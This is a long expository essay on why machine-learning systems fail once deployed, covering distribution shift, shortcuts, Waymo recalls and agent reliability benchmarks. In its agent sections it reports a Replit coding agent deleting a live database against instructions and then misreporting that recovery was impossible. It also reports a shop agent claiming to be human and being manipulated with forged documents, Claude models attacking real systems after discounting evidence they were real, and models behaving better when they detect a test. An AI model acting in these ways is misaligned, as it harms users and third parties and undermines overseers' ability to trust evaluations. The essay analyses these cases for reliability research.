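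### An eye scanner that rejected a fifth of its photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina, which can cause blindness if not treated in time. Google researchers trained a deep network on about 128,000 retinal photographs to detect this damage. In a 2019 test on stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme, the network identified 97% of the patients who needed a referral and human graders identified 74%, with similar false-alarm rates. The test used only photographs clear enough to grade.

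Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, as too poor to assess. Only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room the pupil narrows, which makes the photograph dim. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of the expected 200.

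This was covariate shift, since the photographs changed and the signs of disease did not. Google had prepared for it with a form of selective prediction, making the system decline doubtful photographs rather than guess. The safeguard worked as designed, but it burdened patients and nurses. No test on clear photographs could have measured that burden. Beede and colleagues found it within months because they were there to observe the system in use.

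The network itself performed rather well. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The network detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and their false-alarm rates were almost identical. This result received much less attention than the rejected photographs.

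### Zillow buys too many houses

Zillow, an American property website, publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of each house's value. In 2018 it began buying houses, planning to make light repairs and resell them within months. By mid-2021 a neural network produced the Zestimate, and Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for houses on the market and 6.9% for others. By then Zillow had started using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some houses.

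House prices rose at a record pace in the spring of 2021, then more slowly over the summer. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. On November 2 it announced that it would close its house-buying programme, wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The division lost $881 million that year. Chief executive Rich Barton said house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected.

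The published error rates compared Zillow's estimates with sale prices at about the same time, but its business depended on predicting prices several months ahead. A change in the price of an identical house is concept shift, and accuracy on past sales doesn't limit the error that this shift can cause.

Sellers also choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept 60% of the high ones and 20% of the low ones. Three-quarters of the houses it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average, even though its estimates are right on average across all houses. Margins on reselling houses are thin, so an error of that size matters. It can arise even in a steady market, because the size of each offer affects whether the company gets the house.

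Zillow's loss cannot fairly be attributed to the model alone. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had deliberately raised offers in 2021 to buy more houses. Zillow's larger rival Opendoor kept buying through that autumn, then wrote down its houses by $573 million in the third quarter of 2022, after interest rates had risen. Zillow discovered its errors quickly because every resale revealed one, whereas the sepsis model had been on sale for three years before the Michigan study appeared.

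### Reading the hospital instead of the lung

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. The sepsis model's use of antibiotics as a predictor is close to a shortcut. A held-out test set drawn from the same data contains the same pattern, so relying on it raises the model's score.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but fell to 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

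Zech and colleagues then checked how well the network could have scored without using any medical information. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other institution gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test. A network can easily do this, since one they trained to recognise an image's source was right more than 99.9% of the time. Images differ between hospitals because hospitals use different scanners and technicians place metal markers on the film in different ways.

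The researchers confirmed the explanation by choosing subsets of the training images. When both institutions had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home test. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the fault raised the network's score on the home test, but the network scored lower in Indiana than at home. The size of the loss in Indiana is uncertain because only about 1% of the images there showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five comparisons between home and outside hospitals, performance did not drop significantly.

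A test-set bound computed from the Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health images would have been valid, but only for future patients who came from those two institutions in the same proportions, a mix that no actual hospital has.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when a model hasn't learned an obvious shortcut, its test score may not determine how it behaves on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard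 deviation rose to 2.4 points.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification because the training data and the test don't determine which of many different models training will produce. Bastounis and colleagues proved that stable and unstable networks with the same perfect score can exist. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training produced networks that differed in robustness, but by far less. The effect also appeared in networks for grading retinal photographs, which gave similar results on photographs from familiar cameras but varied more on those from a type of camera missing from their training data.

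A developer who trains one network and tests it once doesn't see this variation. The exact binomial bound would be nearly the same for all 50 networks, so it wouldn't help to pick the most robust one. D'Amour and colleagues propose testing for the particular changes that matter in use, which requires someone to think of them. The variation also depends heavily on the type of change. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles, accuracy was much lower than on the ordinary test, by about the same amount for all 50 networks.

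### How typical are these failures?

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often models fail. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice, such as coming from a new hospital or a new camera. Four of its results for networks with standard training are below.

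| Task | What is new | Score on familiar source | Score on new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs (average F1) | Camera location | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Finding wheat heads in field photographs (accuracy) | Country and field | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing names in program code (accuracy) | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

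The drops are large, but Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the change caused a substantial loss of performance. They also describe realistic changes that caused little or no loss. WILDS can therefore show how far performance can fall under ordinary shifts, but it can't be used to estimate how often large drops occur.

Models can also become less accurate with age alone. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired each of four types of model, from a penalized linear regression to a neural network, with each of 32 datasets. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on a year of data ending at a random date and measuring its error on data from a random later time. They chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out accurate.

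Performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs. In some, the error grew slowly. In others, it stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply. On one weather dataset, the neural network's error rose this way while the linear regression remained accurate. Some models kept a steady median error while their worst errors grew, so an operator who tracked only the median would miss the decline.

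The 91% is less general than it sounds, because the 32 datasets cover roughly four kinds of problem. Fifteen record flight delays at American airports, and 11 record share prices. The percentage also doesn't measure how much worse the models got, only how many of them did. Models of patient traffic and weather performed steadily for several years, even though the patient data drifted downwards.

### Medical models tested in other hospitals

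*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies. Researchers tested a combination of several standard models, trained on Asian data to sort pregnant women by risk, on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865. With the threshold set to give false alarms for 20% of low-risk women, the share of high-risk women the combined model caught fell from 95.7% to 74.5%.

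An AUROC of 0.865 is still respectable, so it is too strong to say that the ranking failed. The predicted probabilities deteriorated more. Calibration error, the average difference between predicted and observed risk, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. That group is small, and the 95% interval for its AUROC is 0.430 to 0.732. Results in Nigeria also depended on the training data. Models trained on one public collection scored 0.920, and models trained on another scored 0.816. Logistic regression lost less performance than the more complex combination.

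A review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research covered 28 studies, with 60,796 patients in total, of models that predict whether a patient's temperature will fall below 36 °C during surgery. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) gives the review's pooled figures. The C-index, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 on training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 at outside hospitals.

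Performance dropped only when the data came from a new source, and the generalization gap was close to zero. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but overfitted models should also have done worse in internal validation. Part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of studies, since not every model was tested on outside data. Many of the models also used measurements taken during the operation, so they could not give a warning beforehand.

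Patel and colleagues searched for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025 and found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients. Because they started from one company's products rather than from known failures, their results are a fairer sample.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
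| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

On average, two of the six tools performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, one fell slightly short, and three did much worse. Performance varied widely between sites, with the deterioration tool's scores ranging from 0.63, on 500 patients with COVID-19, to 0.85. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can be retrained locally. The results from the four hospital systems support that reply, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from local retraining and how much from a better model.

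It is unclear whether the published record makes deployed models look better or worse than they are. Newspapers report failures but rarely cover models that work as promised. Patel and colleagues suspect the opposite bias in medical journals, where disappointing results may go unpublished, so the averages in their study could be too favorable. Many failures may never be discovered because, as Wong and colleagues note, health systems commonly adopt these tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original sepsis model.

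## What has happened when vehicles and agents ran unattended?

Doctors could ignore a bad sepsis alert, and Zillow's managers could stop buying houses, but a driverless car acts on its software's decisions within a fraction of a second, with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest public record of a learned system running this way. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The software can request information from remote staff when a scene is confusing, but it still does the driving.

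### The crash record

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
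| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and three serious ones where they would have had 58.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used an earlier version of the same method. The researchers take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the areas where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because crashes are more frequent in dense districts, Waymo's current analysis weights each district by its share of Waymo's miles. This applies to human drivers the same reweighting that corrects an old test for covariate shift.

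The analysis then raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own to the federal regulator. Without this correction, the 82% would only fall to about 74%. The airbag comparison, which doesn't use the correction, also gives 82%.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is fairly easy to beat. But a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo with cars from 2018–2021 and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. It also says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

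The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently checked Waymo's record in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 64 crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher than the human rate.

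IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. The study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the vehicles examined and states that coding each report by hand will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different objection in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He said Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its record were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by software version would leave too little data for each one.

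A rough comparison of Waymo's published figures suggests that newer versions did better on average, although the mix of cities also changed. An example on its website uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those from the current total leaves about 45 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million, while the human benchmark hardly changed. During the same period, however, the cars repeatedly made mistakes that rarely or never appear in crash statistics.

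### Closed lanes, flooded roads and school buses

None of these comparisons covers the freeway service that Waymo opened to passengers in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

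Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software. It began resuming freeway operations on June 25 and had updated all the driverless cars by June 29. Passenger rides on freeways returned gradually from late July, according to Sataua.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, despite the fix. In early November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. A department spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) that the incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and corrections made after May. Waymo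 then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything.

Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One, over closed freeway lanes, had no final remedy at the end of November, so the cars were staying off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on November 6.

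Most of these failures look like covariate shift. The meaning of cones and closure signs hadn't changed, but the software handled some arrangements of them badly. A system can also fail after recognizing an unusual condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on April 20. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This resembles selective prediction, except that the operator must decide in advance where the system should decline to drive.

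A fix can also fail without anyone noticing at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo software released from August 20, 2025 and replaced that November. In September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring and changed the software. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

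### How a good average can hide a dangerous condition

Waymo's average injury crash rate could be low even if its cars failed often in conditions that make up a tiny share of their miles, as with the spam filter's Welsh mail. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed lane, and that a driverless car has an injury crash once in every 100 of those miles. That would be about 2,650 times the average human rate, but it would add only one injury crash per million miles to Waymo's overall rate, raising it from 0.67 to 1.67. Waymo's rate would still be 56% lower than that of human drivers.

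Waymo's cars have probably prevented hundreds of injuries on city streets, but California still had good reason to stop them from driving among construction workers. The lack of collisions in closed lanes is weak evidence that entering them is safe. If the eleven autumn incidents were independent trials, zero collisions would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident.

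The cars' errors were not independent, which weakens the evidence further. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't repeat the mistake, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one mishandles a lane closure, every other car that reaches it may do the same. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May.

### A database, a city chatbot and a shop

Software agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer, have no public record comparable to Waymo's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins with several well-known incidents, including one at the programming company Replit and one in New York City. Such incidents can't establish a failure rate, but they can show how the conditions in which a system failed differed from those in which people had seen it work.

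In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it online. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's restore function.

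The agent's commands ran on live records, whereas in a coding exercise a wiped database means one failed task and the tester resets it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one. The company can make that change without knowing why the agent ignored its instructions, which remains unclear.

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, shops they could refuse cash, and employers they could take a share of workers' tips. All three are illegal there. The city left the chatbot online with a stronger warning not to treat its answers as legal advice.

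It isn't known what testing the city did beforehand. The questions were ordinary for a business owner, but the right answers depended on local law. In much of the United States, landlords may refuse vouchers and shops may refuse cash, so a model trained on text from the whole country could easily give an answer that is right elsewhere. This doesn't explain the error about tips, which federal law also protects.

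The shop is the best documented of these cases because its owners set it up as an experiment. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the business lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It turned down an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. For a day or so, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

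Andon Labs had previously tested the same model in a simulated vending business, where on average it roughly tripled its starting money. The simulated customers bought according to a formula that responded to prices and, unlike the office staff, they couldn't ask for a discount. The simulation therefore tested ordering and pricing but not bargaining, which accounted for much of the money lost in the office.

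The second round, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools for tracking costs and stock, and a second agent to manage the shopkeeper. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agents still failed in odd ways. For example, they were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

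That winter, reporters at the Wall Street Journal ran a version of the shop in their newsroom and set out to manipulate it. They talked the agent into giving away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and used forged company documents to overrule its manager. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were more hostile than most customers would be, but ordinary customers can also learn that an agent gives in to a certain story. Once they do, more of them will tell it, so the agent's mistakes change the cases it handles next, which doesn't happen with cones or floodwater.

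### Agents that were told the world was simulated

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the models found evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

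The models had the skill for the task, but the testers had given them a false description of the conditions. The models could reasonably believe it at first, since such exercises are normally simulated. But acting on it when it was false harmed other people, so even modest evidence against it should have been enough to make the models stop. Pan and colleagues note that cyber evaluations of this kind ran with ordinary safeguards reduced or disabled, so the incidents don't show how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

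A correct belief about the target might not have prevented the harm. In a separate test in July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project, and the UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario with different instructions. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

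### Which failures could an error bound have caught?

The failures above have three main causes: too little skill in the new conditions, a wrong belief about what the conditions were, and permissions that let one error do lasting damage. Several incidents had more than one cause. The cars in closed lanes sometimes failed to recognize the closure and sometimes recognized it but gave it too little weight. The agents in Anthropic's tests were wrong about their surroundings and had internet access that nobody meant to give them.

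A statistical bound is most useful when a system fails through lack of skill, provided that someone samples the right conditions. New York's chatbot is the clearest example. If a tenth of its answers to ordinary legal questions were wrong, a lawyer who checked 50 randomly chosen answers would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. Testing how a car handles closed lanes takes more work. To show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 varied closures in a row without a failure. That is feasible on test tracks and with safety drivers, and requires far less driving than proving a low death rate. But somebody first has to think of testing closures separately, and the result covers only closures like those in the sample. For the shop, even a large sample of past customers would give little protection once new customers had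 learned which tactics worked.

Wrong beliefs are harder to test for. In a properly sealed simulation, an attack on an outside company can't reach its target, so the measured harm is zero however the model behaves. A developer could instead count how often a model continues after seeing evidence that its surroundings are real, and compute a bound on that rate. The bound would apply to deployment only if the model behaved the same way there as in testing. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also more often produced statements that they were being tested. If a model behaves better because it detects a test, test cases and real cases are not exchangeable, and adding more test cases doesn't make the bound apply to deployment.

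A bound on how often errors occur doesn't limit how much damage a single error can do. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% could still have a good average.

An agent's permissions limit how much damage each error can do. When OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs without the user's confirmation in 2025, the loss was about $31, including delivery. Hoeffding's inequality and most of the other bounds need a maximum possible loss, and permissions are one way to set it. A coding agent whose account has no right to alter the live database can't wipe it through that account, whatever commands it issues and however unusual the request, as long as the access controls work. An agent still needs some permissions to be useful. Anthropic's shopkeeper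 agent had to be able to set prices, but ordinary software could have rejected any sale below cost.

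## Do larger models and broader training data solve the problem?

Permissions limit the damage an error can do. A better model might also make fewer errors, even in conditions its developers never tested. In 2022 LeCun predicted that most of deep learning's known weaknesses would disappear in models trained generically. These models do make fewer errors under many kinds of distribution shift, but most of the measured gain comes from training data that already include the changed conditions. Agents built on newer models succeed more often, but they are only slightly better at getting the same result twice or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

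### Accuracy above the line

On ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues re-collected in 2019, models' scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against their scores on the original ImageNet test. A model that does well on ImageNetV2 may therefore simply be more accurate everywhere. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by subtracting the accuracy that the line predicts:

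effective robustness = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. For a model that scores 76% on the old test, the line might predict 64% on the new one. If the model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to make networks robust gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that left most of the gap. Because ordinary accuracy predicts so much of a model's performance under shift, Kalita and Singh argue that any other score computed on familiar data should count as a sign of robustness only if it predicts better than accuracy does.

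OpenAI's CLIP then scored far above the line. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues trained it to match 400 million web images with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet, has the same accuracy as CLIP on the original test.

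| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2, re-collected photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet, household objects at unusual angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch, drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a similar network got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

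The last row overstates CLIP's advantage, because the collectors chose photographs that a model similar to ResNet-101 had misclassified. The other gains are still large, except on ImageNetV2, which resembles the original test most closely. CLIP lost some of its advantage when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's labelled examples. Accuracy on the original test rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly.

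### What the training data already contain

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for its greater robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text to name the categories, and the training objective. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of more than 400,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on the captioned images. The model was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. The variety of the training images accounted for nearly all of CLIP's gain in robustness.

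Radford and colleagues had already found a gap in CLIP's training data. CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels. When they searched the 400 million training images, they found almost none that looked like MNIST digits. They described CLIP as an attempt to get around brittle generalization by training on data varied enough to cover every input, and called it naive to assume this would always work.

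Models have a similar problem with rare subjects. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five training collections. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency. So if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take 9,000 more examples.

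It is therefore unclear whether the shifted tests are still new to models trained on web data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024). They retrained CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing images that were more similar to the test images than any image in ImageNet's training set is. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near copies of the test images do not explain CLIP's success.

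*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) removed whole styles from the training data instead. A model that had seen only natural photographs did much worse on drawings and paintings, and the paper concluded that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalization to new styles. The two results are compatible, because CLIP doesn't need to have seen a particular sketch of a violin but benefits greatly from having seen many sketches.

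The explanation matters for predicting how a model will perform under new conditions, because a good score on last year's shifts is weak evidence about a shift that the training data don't contain. It may not matter to an operator whose conditions the data already cover. If the data include photographs from a clinic's type of camera, for example, the model will probably work better there whichever explanation is right. Few developers of the largest models publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the data already covered the shift in a given test.

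Broad data help much more with covariate shift than with concept shift. More text from the rest of the country would not have taught New York City's chatbot the local law. Unlike an older classifier, a large language model can be given the new rule in its prompt and may apply it correctly without retraining, but someone first has to notice that the rule has changed.

Larger models and broader training data do not guarantee performance when conditions change. Effective robustness is an average measured on particular tests, and the error bounds that tighten as models grow still cover only text from the same source as the training data.

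### Fifteen models, five runs each

For agents, accuracy on a changed test is only part of the problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

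Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They grouped the results into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Change over 24 months |
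|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rewording | Near the ceiling for failures and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration) and is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination) | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
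| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Far fewer violations in recent models |

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which it completes a task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. The first scores 1 because it always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second scores 0.04 because it completes each task in 60% of runs. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second would fail 40% of runs on any task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

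Better calibration means that an agent's average confidence is closer to its real success rate. But an operator who uses confidence to decide which tasks to hand to a person, a form of selective prediction, needs discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. On GAIA, discarding the least confident answers made most models somewhat more accurate. On τ-bench, it worked no better than discarding answers at random for most models, even though discrimination had improved there. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better.

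Rewording requests hurt performance more than broken tools did, especially on GAIA. A web-browsing agent that reads a request slightly differently may start a different search and never return to the right one, whereas an airline agent still has only a few valid actions to choose from. The injected changes were mild and did not include the database migrations and new software versions that agents meet in use, so the high scores for formats are weak evidence of how agents would handle them.

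Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Rabanser and colleagues list weaknesses including the use of only two benchmarks, one set of supporting software for each, and a language model to judge rule violations. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so a success rate of 80% can have a standard error of about 8 points, which is too large to distinguish models with similar scores. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are older than the best ones now available.

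A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. But accuracy short of perfect can still guarantee high consistency. An agent with an overall success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

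Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, so that models never get close to perfect scores. Harder benchmarks help researchers compare models, but a deployed task such as handling airline refunds doesn't get harder every year. On a fixed and narrow task, enough capability may eventually make the agent consistent too. That still wouldn't show that the agent is robust, because an agent that is 99% accurate on the usual requests could have any accuracy on unusual ones.

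### One hundred steps

A small error rate per step can become a large error rate per task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent could make an error in only about one step in 950. A mild shift in conditions can also do serious damage. If it lowers the success rate per step from 99% to 98%, the agent completes only 13% of tasks.

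Real agents can correct some of their errors. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, see that it fails and try again. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% per step, and it completes 90% of the tasks. This works only when the agent can detect the error and reverse the step, and it can't reverse a step such as sending an email to a customer.

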